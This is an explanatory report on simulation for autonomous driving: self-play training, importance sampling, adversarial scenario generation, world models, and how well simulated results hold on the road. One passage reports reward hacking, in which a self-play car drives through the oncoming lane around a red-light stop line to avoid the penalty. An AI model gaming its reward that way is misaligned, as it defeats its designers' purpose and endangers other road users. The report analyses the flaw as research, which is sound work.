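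Each training episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds in an area 200 metres square, with 32 vehicles, up to 48 more parked near the roadside, and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. The network can observe the 63 nearest objects and 200 nearby pieces of road. A vehicle receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and −C(1 + 0.1v) for a collision with another vehicle or the edge of the road, where C is a random weight between 0 and 1. Crossing a red light carries a penalty of up to 1, and there are smaller terms for comfort, keeping to the lane and moving forward. The researchers left out any penalty for passing a stop sign because their map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. They treated every sign as a give-way, since those are much more common in Tartu.

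They trained two networks. One, of a type called Deep Sets, resembles Gigaflow's but has a memory. The other is a Transformer, the design behind most language models. Both have about 600,000 adjustable weights, a tenth as many as Gigaflow, and each trained for 8 to 10 days on a single, newer GPU. In that time the Deep Sets network gained 630 years of driving experience and the Transformer, which is slower to run, gained only 57, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

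| Test | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, driving score | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.32% | 2.20% |

The scores look dreadful, but Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the failures and found that many had little to do with dangerous driving.

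| Failure in CARLA | How often | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the line before the light turned red, but was not yet fully in the junction | 84% of 110 red-light violations | Different rules |
| Drove around the red light's stop line through the oncoming lane | 16% of the 110 | Flawed reward |
| Passed a stop sign with nobody to give way to | 62% of 117 stop-sign violations | Different rules |
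| Gave way, but stopped before or after the sign | 24% of the 117 | Different rules |
| Failed to stop and created a danger | 14% of the 117 | No reward for giving way |
| Got stuck facing an oncoming car, or in a tight turn | 17% of routes | Habits from self-play; unfamiliar map |
| Took a wrong turning | 45% of routes | Unclear, though stopped cars often blocked the way |

About 85% of the examined violations at lights and signs came from a mismatch between the rules in training and those in CARLA. The Transformer did about as well as Gigaflow on collisions with cars and pedestrians in CARLA. It was five times worse in Waymax, where it often drove too close to the road edge or to other vehicles.

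The detour through the oncoming lane is an example of reward hacking, in which a program collects a reward or avoids a penalty in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points if it touches the line. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so a car can swerve into that lane to get around the line and enter the junction on red without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalising cars for driving through the junction while the light is red. Gigaflow ran very few red lights in the same tests, even though, as far as they can tell, it used almost the same reward, and nobody has explained the difference.

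The deadlocks have more to do with self-play. When the program pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both braked and then neither moved, which is the "both wait" outcome of the yielding game. In training, the other driver was a copy that might have backed off or squeezed past, but CARLA's scripted drivers just wait. Sisask and colleagues list overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one likely reason for the gap with Gigaflow. In the other kind of blockage, the car stopped halfway round a tight turn despite having enough room. This may simply be because the Tartu programs had never seen turns like these, whereas Gigaflow had trained on versions of CARLA's own maps.

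The effect of network size is unclear. Larger networks did little better in early experiments, but none of the Tartu programs had nearly as much experience as Gigaflow's. The researchers changed the map, the rewards, the networks and the amount of training together, so their study can't show which change hurt performance most. The main text of Apple's paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but its detailed list of rewards includes one only for red lights.

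### Which traffic rules emerge by themselves

Sisask and colleagues also tested the Transformer on its training map of Tartu, where unfamiliar roads could not explain any failures. In each of 128 trials, it started in the wrong lane for an upcoming turn, and it changed lanes in time in 127. It was not explicitly rewarded for this, but turning from the wrong lane tends to cause trouble with other cars, so learning to change lanes first helps it avoid collisions.

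However, the program often did not follow the traffic rules on priority at junctions. In 63 trials, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the trials the car on the main road let the other go first. When the researchers hid the give-way lines from the program, its behaviour changed in only one trial. As in the yielding game, the copies had found conventions that worked between themselves but often differed from those human drivers follow.

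The program was also inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for someone waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 trials. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped 14% of the time, drove behind them 71% of the time and cut in front of them 15% of the time. Training had taught it not to hit people, but a car passing close behind them would still alarm most pedestrians.

These are better evidence against pure self-play than the low CARLA scores. More training could well improve the program's judgement of distances, but it won't by itself teach the program that Estonian law favours the main road. Someone has to put that rule into the reward or the training data. Even that can be difficult, because the researchers have not yet found a general way to detect with software whether a car has given way.

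### From object positions to camera images

Training directly on camera images would make self-play far slower, because a network large enough to interpret them takes much longer to run and to adjust. Rowe and colleagues avoided this in June 2026 by training two programs, a teacher and a student. The teacher learned to drive by self-play for 25 billion steps, much as Gigaflow did, using exact object positions, while the student had to learn from images.

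Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws a crude view from the car, in which vehicles and people are boxes, lanes are thin strips and traffic lights are small spheres. It can produce about 50,000 views a second on one GPU. Copies of the student drive all the cars in a scene, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat recorded movements. In the training method, called self-play DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the teacher takes over at each point in a parallel copy of the simulation and shows the path it would follow from there. The student learns to match that path, so it also practises recovering from its own mistakes. In a test with a simpler network, the method reached the same standard as self-play with rewards alone in about 3,000 times fewer steps.

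The student then had to switch from box drawings to real photographs. The researchers paired camera images with box drawings of the same scenes. They adjusted only the part of the network that interprets images, until it gave the planning part similar signals for both, and left the planning part as it was after self-play. When they did not match these signals directly, one version of the student scored 18.5 instead of 33.2 on HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images reconstructed from recorded drives.

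The best self-play version scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, while the same network trained to copy human drivers scored 35.7. The gap was larger for a simpler version of the network, which scored 33.2 with self-play and 20.7 with imitation. On NAVSIM-v2, which uses real camera data, the best self-play version scored 50.1 and the same network trained by imitation scored 48.3, but another imitator with extra simulated training data reached 54.7. The self-play program also did worse than the imitator in HUGSIM's hardest scenes (21.6 against 32.5), where aggressive drivers try to cause crashes. It often gave way to them and got stuck, whereas the imitator drove fast enough to escape. When the self-play program hit something, its average speed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitator.

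Driving skills learned in a world of boxes can carry over to real images, and self-play can beat plain imitation. But even the best program completed only about half of its HUGSIM routes on average. A car also cannot learn about debris, bad weather or strange obstacles from a world of boxes, and these make up much of the long tail.

### Richer streets, pedestrians and cyclists

Gigaflow relied on random placement on a handful of artificial maps to produce difficult situations. The vehicle-software company Applied Intuition has since built more of the difficulty into its simulated worlds. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) starts with street maps from Waymo's and nuPlan's recordings, plus five CARLA towns, and adds roadworks, groups of crashed cars, parked vehicles, jaywalkers and traffic lights with varying patterns. The training uses no human driving data.

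TerraZero can simulate 1.3 million steps a second on one GPU and 2.8 million on eight. That is a little more than twice as fast as Gigaflow, which reached 1.2 million on eight GPUs after it began discarding uninformative steps. Wu and colleagues put Gigaflow's speed at 530,000, which matches its rate before that change and would make TerraZero about five times as fast. TerraZero's best driving program ranked first on both nuPlan's standard test and InterPlan, a set of rarer and more interactive scenes. The researchers knew of no other fully learned program that had done so.

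TerraZero's programs also learned to drive on the left where local traffic does, without explicit instruction. This is less surprising because the map gives the direction of each lane. The simulator also penalises driving the wrong way, but it had no such penalty for ignoring priority at a Tartu junction.

Gigaflow had also given every road user the same physics, so its pedestrians moved like very small cars. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) corrected this, using TerraZero's simulator and 32 GPUs. Its cars, pedestrians and cyclists share the part of the network that interprets the scene, but each type has its own memory, set of actions and rewards. Pedestrians can turn and stop like people on foot, and they prefer pavements and crossings but may occasionally jaywalk. Cyclists tend to keep to the edge of the lane. A car's penalty for hitting a pedestrian is twice that for hitting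 another vehicle.

SHRED scored 0.631 for realism on the 2023 version of Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, against 0.619 for Gigaflow, which used a simple script for its pedestrians in this test. SHRED's score fell to 0.604 when all its road users had the same physics and rewards, so the improvement comes from having separate types of road user. The improvement is small, since recorded drivers score 0.722 on this version and the best imitator in Apple's comparison reached 0.659. SHRED also had the highest score among the driving programs its makers compared on InterPlan.

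### Keeping the program close to human habits

Other researchers doubt that better rewards and simulated worlds will be enough, and add some human driving data to self-play. SPACER, the 2025 system by Chang and colleagues, uses their token-based model of recorded traffic to calculate part of the reward. This part is higher for movements a human driver would be likely to make.

Suppose the reward includes the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to each action. At a junction where 98% of human drivers on the side road wait, waiting lowers the program's reward by 0.02 and going lowers it by 3.9. If the rest of the reward is the same whoever goes first, this difference is enough to make the program adopt the human convention. A large enough collision penalty can still outweigh it in an emergency. Chang and colleagues report that SPACER was the first self-play system to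 compete with the best imitators while remaining practical at large scale. However, the program inherits the reference model's mistakes, including those caused by rare behaviour missing from the recordings.

The self-play program in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* needed only 30 minutes of human driving, 2,500 times less than comparable methods use, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies* (2026). Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. This makes sense if self-play can teach the car to steer, merge and avoid collisions, and the recordings mainly have to show which of several workable conventions people follow. Thirty minutes can't contain many unusual situations, though, so the recordings are useful for teaching common habits.

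### Self-play in commercial vehicles

Companies have begun to use self-play in products meant for real roads. PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, fills its simulator with drivers trained by self-play and uses the resulting traffic to train its SuperDrive software. It creates conflicts, for instance by telling 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same moment. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the safety of SuperDrive's driving is "now moving beyond human capability", but gives no road results to support this. SuperDrive also depends on more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, and a separate safety layer checks each path before the truck follows it.

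Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and driverless systems, trains its driving policy by self-play on maps of real roads, a method it calls Artificial Community Intelligence. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, quotes chief executive Amnon Shashua as saying the company can reach "a billion training hours overnight". That is about 114,000 years of driving, or 12 times Gigaflow's entire run. Shashua also called the idea "fully productized". Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) explains that the simulator, much like Gigaflow, works with objects and their movements instead of realistic images, and that formal safety rules still govern the car's immediate decisions.

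Neither company reports how its vehicles drive on public roads with and without self-play training. Even a good safety record would not show how much self-play contributes, because both systems combine it with human data or separate safety checks.

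## Generating rare situations in simulation

A simulator full of dangerous events gives a misleading crash rate unless the developer corrects for how rare those events really are. A statistical method called importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each simulated crash.

### Importance sampling

Suppose that on one trip in a million another driver pulls out of a side street without looking, and that the tested software crashes in 20% of these cases. The true rate of such crashes is one in five million trips. If simulated drivers pull out without looking as rarely as real ones, the developer has to simulate 100 million trips to see about 100 such cases and 20 crashes.

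Now suppose the developer makes a driver pull out on one simulated trip in a hundred. About 10,000 trips will then produce the same 100 drivers and 20 crashes. Each crash has to count for less, because the event that led to it was 10,000 times too common. Its weight is the true probability P divided by the sampled probability q:

W = P / q = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

Twenty crashes with this weight add up to 0.002. Dividing by 10,000 trips gives 0.0000002, or one crash in five million trips, which is the correct rate, found with a ten-thousandth of the computing. Crashes on the other trips have a weight of about 1.01, so they count almost normally.

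The estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the value of P. If real drivers pull out on one trip in 100,000, the weight should be 0.001 and the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The simulator would show about 20 crashes in either case, so running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. The developer has to get P from real traffic, where the event is rare.

Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, measure part of this uncertainty by refitting the traffic model to many random resamples of the recorded data. Each time, they reweight the existing simulated runs instead of running them again. If the resulting estimates vary widely, there is too little recorded data to support the original estimate. But an event missing from the recordings will also be missing from every resample.

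Developers often fill such gaps by assuming a mathematical curve, and the choice of curve can greatly affect the results. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, used recordings of German motorways to simulate drivers. When the drivers' accelerations followed a bell curve, they had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. Real drivers, at about two crashes per million miles, would have had around 70. With a curve that makes extreme accelerations more common, the simulated rate was 3.1 crashes per million miles. The comparison seems a little unfair to the bell curve, because the fitted formula implies that real accelerations varied about twice as much as the researchers' network predicted, and a wider bell curve would also have produced more extreme accelerations.

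### Dense reinforcement learning

Choosing q is difficult too. The ideal choice would make every simulated run end in a crash, but *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) points out that calculating it requires the probability the developer is trying to find. A drive also involves many decisions by other road users, and the drive's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If a simulator makes each of 100 decisions 10% more likely than in real traffic, the weight falls to about 1/13,800. Weights can then differ so much between runs that a few crashes dominate the estimate.

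Liu and Feng, who proved the theorem about rare events in training, published a solution with Sun and other colleagues in Nature in 2023. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated traffic behaves normally almost all the time. Every tenth of a second, the simulator picks one of 31 accelerations or a left or right lane change for each surrounding car, using probabilities taken from recorded driving. It also makes a rough calculation of whether the tested car could crash within about a second. If it could, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous move, and the simulator records the weight.

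The network learns only from these critical moments. Training discards the uneventful steps and joins up the rest, so that a crash is linked directly to the decisions that led to it. In the two-lane highway experiment, this removed 95.7% of runs entirely and 99.78% of all steps. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, it made no progress when trained on every step but learned well once the researchers removed 99.3% of the steps.

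The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% either way, at 90% confidence.

| What was tested | Tests in ordinary simulated traffic | Tests with the dense method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 400 m of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated car, 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated car, busy German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
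| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving program. It drove on physical tracks while a simulator supplied virtual cars for it to react to, so hitting one did no damage.

On the two-lane highway, the method made crashes about 20,000 times as common but cut the number of tests needed by a factor of only 2,100, because the crashes had uneven weights. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

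Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and got the same crash rate, within the precision of the estimate, as they did from the weighted results. This is good evidence that the correction works, but it doesn't test the traffic model, because both sets of tests used the same one. The correction requires every event that could cause a crash to have some chance of appearing in the tests. This simulator contained vehicles and various road layouts but no bad weather or roadworks, so its crash rate leaves out the crashes those would cause.

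### Adversarial search

A developer who mainly wants to find faults can skip the weights and search for crashes. In adversarial search, a program controls one or more of the surrounding cars and earns a reward when the tested car crashes. This method can find dangerous situations that an engineer might not think of. In one example from Feng and colleagues, one car cut in front of the tested car while two others closed in from behind, leaving it nowhere to go.

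The easiest way to cause a crash in simulation is often to make it unavoidable. Suppose the tested car and an oncoming car are each travelling at 15 metres per second, and the oncoming car swerves across the centre line when they are 20 metres apart. They collide two thirds of a second later, before most drivers would have started to brake. A developer learns almost nothing from this crash, and software trained on many such crashes might learn to stop for every oncoming car.

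Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how often crashes from several generators were avoidable and how often the attacking car drove implausibly. They kept the attacking car's path fixed and replaced the tested software with a model of a "careful and competent" driver from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. If this driver avoided the crash, the software should have avoided it too. They also counted the moments when the attacking car accelerated, braked or turned more sharply than their limits for plausible driving.

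| Generator | Crashes the careful driver avoided | Moments of implausible motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS, by Xiao and colleagues | 88.7% | 0.04% |

By this standard, more than half of the crashes from each of the three older generators were therefore useless as evidence against the software. The standard is a little too lenient on the software, because the careful driver can brake but not swerve. That may be partly why the figure for CARS dropped to 57.5% at roundabouts, where cars approach from the side.

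Other researchers have found more obvious failures. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* shows attacking cars from two older methods, CAT and SEAL, driving off the map while trying to cause a crash. *RCG* (2025) criticizes such methods for focusing too much on getting close to a collision, and bases its attacks on patterns from real crashes. *SaFeR* (2026) uses a learned limit to keep the attacking car from creating situations that no car could escape.

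*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) checks each scenario by having an expert program with perfect knowledge of the surroundings and precise control of the car drive through it. This removes impossible scenarios, but it may keep some that only a superhuman driver could survive. Those could be useful for training, but failing them wouldn't show that the software is worse than a human driver. Even when a fair scenario reveals a fault, the developer still needs to know how often the situation arises to judge how much the fault matters.

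### Scenes from generative models

All these methods rearrange things that are already in the simulator, usually cars. A world model, which learns to generate scenes that change in response to actions, can add things that nobody has built by hand. Waymo's engineers started from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. They then trained it further to use what it had learned from flat video to generate both camera images and three-dimensional lidar signals in the form that Waymo's sensors produce.

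Engineers can control the Waymo World Model by changing what the car does or by changing the layout of the scene, including the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also describe what they want in words, from a different time of day to an entirely invented scene. Waymo has exposed its software to simulations of a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the signals that a Waymo car would have received at that spot.

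The examples are impressive, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Lidar is a particular concern because lidar recordings of elephants, unlike videos, must be very scarce. The model therefore has to infer how an elephant would reflect a laser from what it has learned about other objects.

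NVIDIA's OmniDreams, from June 2026, is a similar model with published code and results. In closed-loop driving, it generates only camera images. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes training a general video model on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. At each step, a separate simulator draws the lanes and road users as lines and boxes, and OmniDreams turns the drawing into realistic images, guided by its recent images and a text description of the weather and lighting. With one camera, it can produce 68 images a second on a single GPU. The paths of the other road users are fixed in advance, for example from a recording, so OmniDreams still has the problems of log replay.

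NVIDIA tested four driving programs in 501 scenes, once with OmniDreams and once with a simulator that reconstructs recorded places. Both simulators ranked the programs in the same order. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because three of the four were the same program with one, two and four cameras. It would be surprising if fewer cameras had helped. The test also compared the simulators only with each other, not with real roads.

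Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation, the July 2026 system by Gu and colleagues, generates behaviour instead of images. Its characters, which are run by language models, include a pedestrian chasing a hat in the wind, a drunk staggering into the road and residents dancing in the street. The researchers built more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types and tested eight existing planning programs on those most likely to cause collisions. The best program scored 0.651 out of 1 on a measure that rewards progress but gives zero to any run in which the program causes a crash. The program that made the most progress scored only 0.373 because it drove much less safely.

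In these collision tests, the people repeated movements that the language models had generated beforehand, so an evaluation took 1.5 hours, compared with 15.1 hours for a separate set of tests in which people responded live. It also meant that a pedestrian chasing a hat could not jump back from the car. The live tests assessed judgement, such as when to honk or obey a police officer. A simple planner scored 0.353 on them, and adding a language model raised this to 0.389. When the language model could also order the car to stop, the car broke far fewer of the rules for each scene, but the score fell to 0.309 because the car often failed to make progress.

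The two approaches cover different parts of the long tail. Gu and colleagues left out snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris because their simulator couldn't represent them well. World models can represent these well, but someone has to specify what the people in the scene will do.

### Which rare events can engineers generate?

If engineers can create any scene by describing it, they have nearly solved the long tail for known rare events, such as a burning vehicle or a driver on the wrong side of the road. They can list these events, generate thousands of versions of each and keep the hard ones as regression tests.

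New combinations of familiar things are harder because there are so many of them. With 200 familiar elements, such as a stop sign, a construction worker and heavy rain, there are 1.3 million possible groups of three and 65 million groups of four. A generator can sample these groups but can't cover them all, and most would be harmless. Small details also change what a scene means, as with Koopman's construction worker holding a stop sign. A model could draw that scene perfectly, but nobody will test for the detail until they realise it matters.

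Generative simulation helps most with hazards that engineers already know about, and less with events that nobody thinks to request. Gu and colleagues began with about 80 types of scenario that their annotators had collected from their own driving experience. This is sensible, but it can't produce an event that none of them had met or imagined. Random generation might produce a few such events by accident, and adversarial search might find some unexpected movements. Software would then have to recognise that the car had handled them badly, which is difficult if nobody has said what good handling would be. Koopman's objection that simulation only tests what people have thought of therefore still applies to much of what engineers haven't foreseen.

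### The right response and the true frequency

A generated scene can show whether the software detects an obstacle and stops in time. It is less reliable when the right response depends on what happens next. If the car edges past the elephant, the animal might ignore it, back away or charge. The model will generate one of these outcomes, but probably few of its training videos showed an elephant reacting to a driverless taxi. A picture of a flooded street also doesn't show whether the water is shallow enough to drive through. Driving software trained on such scenes could learn to do things that are safe only in the simulator.

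People can choose a safe response to many strange events without a simulator. The car can slow down, stop or turn around, and ask remote assistance for help. Testing whether it does this requires a much less capable simulation than testing whether it can squeeze past. In other scenes, the right response depends on custom or law. Gu and colleagues themselves decided that a car should honk at residents dancing in the road but not at pilgrims kneeling in it, and their simulator can test whether a program follows this judgement.

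Generated scenes also can't show how often an event, such as meeting an elephant, happens on real roads. Counting events in a world model's unprompted output wouldn't help either, because its training data don't match ordinary traffic. NVIDIA, for example, gave extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and complicated interactions when it trained OmniDreams. Importance sampling therefore needs a true probability P from another source for the numerator of its fraction.

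Real driving can put an upper limit on how often a rare event happens. If Waymo's cars had never encountered an event in their 270 million miles, its rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. The fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, so it might still encounter the event about twice a year.

Engineers can also use road data to estimate roughly how common the unimagined events are as a group. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, does this by counting the kinds of event that have turned up exactly once. Suppose Waymo has met 54 kinds of hazard exactly once in 270 million miles (the 54 is invented). It should then expect a completely new kind about once every 5 million miles, or ten times a quarter. The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, and it depends on how engineers sort hazards into kinds. It also doesn't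 identify the next new hazard, so engineers can't generate it until a car meets it or somebody thinks of it.

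## How well results in simulation hold on the road

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's performance in simulation and its performance on real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) says this gap can give engineers false confidence or false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than the road, so the software passes tests that it would fail in traffic. Faults in the simulator can cause false alarms, in which software that would work in traffic fails the test and engineers waste time on problems that don't exist.

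As driving software improves, false alarms caused by the simulator's own errors make up a larger share of the failures in simulation. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 simulated tests would also end in a crash on a real road. The simulator reproduces 90 of those crashes, and its errors produce false crashes in 1% of the other tests. Engineers then have 189 crashes to examine, and just over half are false. After they fix all but ten of the real problems, the simulator shows nine real crashes and about 100 false ones. Apple's researchers saw this with Gigaflow, where simulator bugs caused most of the remaining crashes.

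### The parts of the gap

Researchers measure how much of the difference between simulation and the road comes from sensors by running the same software on real and simulated images of the same scene, as Li and colleagues did with UniAD. Developers can narrow this difference by modelling how rain and spray affect lidar, using a learned model to make simulated images more realistic, or mixing real images into the training data. But *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners from several companies still found lighting and shadows costly or difficult to reproduce.

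How well simulated results hold on the road also depends on how accurately the simulator models vehicle physics. Researchers can measure this by giving a real car and its virtual copy the same task and comparing their paths. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeated simulated tests with a real car on a track. The virtual car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model the effect of driving slightly uphill.

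Developers can use such measurements to correct the physics model, and they can also vary the physics at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. For example, a car's braking distance is roughly v² / (2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second, the car needs about 14 metres to stop if μ is 0.8 and 29 metres if μ is 0.4. Software trained only with the higher friction will brake too late on a slippery road. If each training run uses a different value between 0.4 and 0.8, the software has to learn to leave more room or to estimate the grip from how the car responds.

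At 15 metres per second, a steering delay of 0.2 seconds means the car travels another 3 metres before it starts to turn, so developers can randomise this delay in simulation, as well as the road's grip. But if the software can't tell how much grip the car has, it may drive as though every road were slippery. Randomisation also doesn't prepare the software for differences in a quantity that engineers haven't thought to vary.

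Another option is to use a real car and simulate only its surroundings, as Feng and colleagues did with their Lincoln. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared several such arrangements on a small indoor vehicle. Adding virtual objects to real surroundings produced more realistic sensor data than placing the vehicle in a simulated world. Real hardware can also reveal timing problems. One practitioner in *In the Driver's Seat* noted that a model may behave differently after engineers compress it to run on the car's own computer.

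Researchers usually check the simulated behaviour of other road users by comparing their movements with recorded ones, as in Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge. They can also bring real people into the simulator. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compares how pedestrians behave towards a driverless vehicle in a real setting and in a virtual copy of that setting.

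A simulator can reproduce every scene accurately and still give the wrong crash rate if its mix of scenes is unrealistic. Simulation City and importance sampling both address this, but Waymo's announcement of Simulation City gives no figures for how closely the simulated outcomes match those on real roads.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and the road, and 193 of them addressed only one aspect of it. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as the accuracy of the sensor signals together with the behaviour of the car. A study can therefore show that simulated images have become more realistic without showing that the software passes and fails the same tests in simulation as it would on the road.

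### Simulated training data, tested on recordings

Simulated data can improve how software responds to recorded scenes. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from about 100,000 recorded scenes and moved the car up to 2 metres sideways and 20 metres along the road from where the human driver had taken it. The surrounding cars responded according to the Intelligent Driver Model, and new camera images came from a reconstruction of the place. In one version of the method, a rule-based planner with exact knowledge of the scene then produced an example of how to drive on from the new position. This gave the software training in recovering from positions that human drivers rarely get into.

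The researchers trained four versions of driving software with and without the simulated scenes. The table shows their best scores out of 100 on ordinary recordings and on a harder test with one recorded stage and one generated stage.

| Software | Ordinary recordings | Hard test, recorded stage | Hard test, generated stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 81.5 → 84.4 | 61.3 → 66.3 | 39.2 → 44.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 84.2 → 85.9 | 66.7 → 67.5 | 40.5 → 46.8 |
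| GTRS-Dense, smaller | 82.3 → 84.6 | 67.1 → 72.4 | 55.8 → 63.4 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 84.0 → 84.8 | 70.4 → 72.5 | 58.5 → 65.4 |

Every score went up, but in the hard test the average gain was twice as large on generated scenes (6.6 points) as on recorded ones (3.3). This may be because the generated stage contains more of the unusual positions that the training covered. It may also be because the test used the same kind of reconstructed images as the training data, which the software had already learned to handle. More realistic traffic, which reacts to the car, also helped. The larger GTRS-Dense scored higher overall on the hard test with 120,000 scenes of reactive traffic (46.7) than with 141,000 scenes without it (45.6).

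Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTron-Sim*, report larger gains in difficult conditions. They trained a driving program based on a language model on 28,130 samples from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and then again with 47,553 simulated samples added. The simulated set contained far more night driving, rain and turns, along with 13 kinds of high-risk event such as jaywalking and sudden cut-ins. With the simulated samples, the average error in the program's proposed path, compared with the human driver's, fell by about half overall in difficult conditions. It fell from 1.40 to 0.81 metres at night, from 1.32 to 0.64 in turns and from 1.15 to 0.56 in rain. In easy conditions it fell by only 7–13%.

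Part of that gain made up for the program's weak results before the researchers added simulated data. At that point it did worse in all three hard conditions than VAD, an older program, which had errors of 0.94, 0.87 and 0.83 metres. This comparison is rough, because the paper gives VAD a larger error in another test. The same simulated data improved VAD by about 1% or less in those conditions, so the benefit depends heavily on the software. It also depends on the choice of scenes. Simulated data with the same mix of conditions as nuScenes cut the new program's error in turns by 8%, while the set that emphasised hard cases cut it by 52%.

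Night, rain and turns are also fairly ordinary, so the improvement of about 50% is weak evidence of how the software would handle rare situations. Both studies tested software on recorded or reconstructed scenes, and neither put it in control of a car on a road. In the nuScenes test, the car never followed the proposed path. In the WorldOcc comparison, scores from that kind of test had almost no correlation with performance in closed-loop driving.

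### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has used simulation to test how its software would have handled fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2021) identified 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the company's Phoenix service area. They could simulate 72 of them. They left out the other 35 because they lacked records or a suitable map, the speed limit was above 45 miles per hour, or there was no ordinary car for the software to replace.

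An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing which company would use the results or why. Waymo then replaced one human driver at a time with its software, either the initiator, whose unexpected action (such as running a red light) led to the crash, or the responder, who had to react.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
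|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four less severe ones, a vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the software braked too late to avoid a collision. The car's speed at impact was 19–66% lower than the human driver's had been. In the best of these cases, the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%, and in the worst from 48% to 37%.

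Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) said the software avoided the "vast majority" of the responder crashes without hard braking or urgent steering. The figure in the paper is 62.5%, or 20 of the 32 crashes the software avoided.

The perfect result for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because these drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without a safe gap, and Waymo designs its software not to do these things. Responding to someone else's mistake is a harder test, but here the comparison is unfair to humans. The data include only fatal crashes, so human drivers in the responder role necessarily score zero out of 39. A later Waymo study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, used the same crashes to compare the software with a model of a human driver. Both drove identically until the moment of danger, so the study compared only their emergency responses.

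The simulations also had to include details missing from police reports. Some of the modeling choices made the test harder for Waymo. The other driver never tried to avoid the crash, and Waymo ran each case five times and counted the worst result. Other choices probably made it easier. The records contained little about surrounding traffic, so other cars rarely blocked the view, and the simulated sensors always performed at the real sensors' average level. The researchers acknowledge that the software avoided some crashes at junctions by small margins, so slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome.

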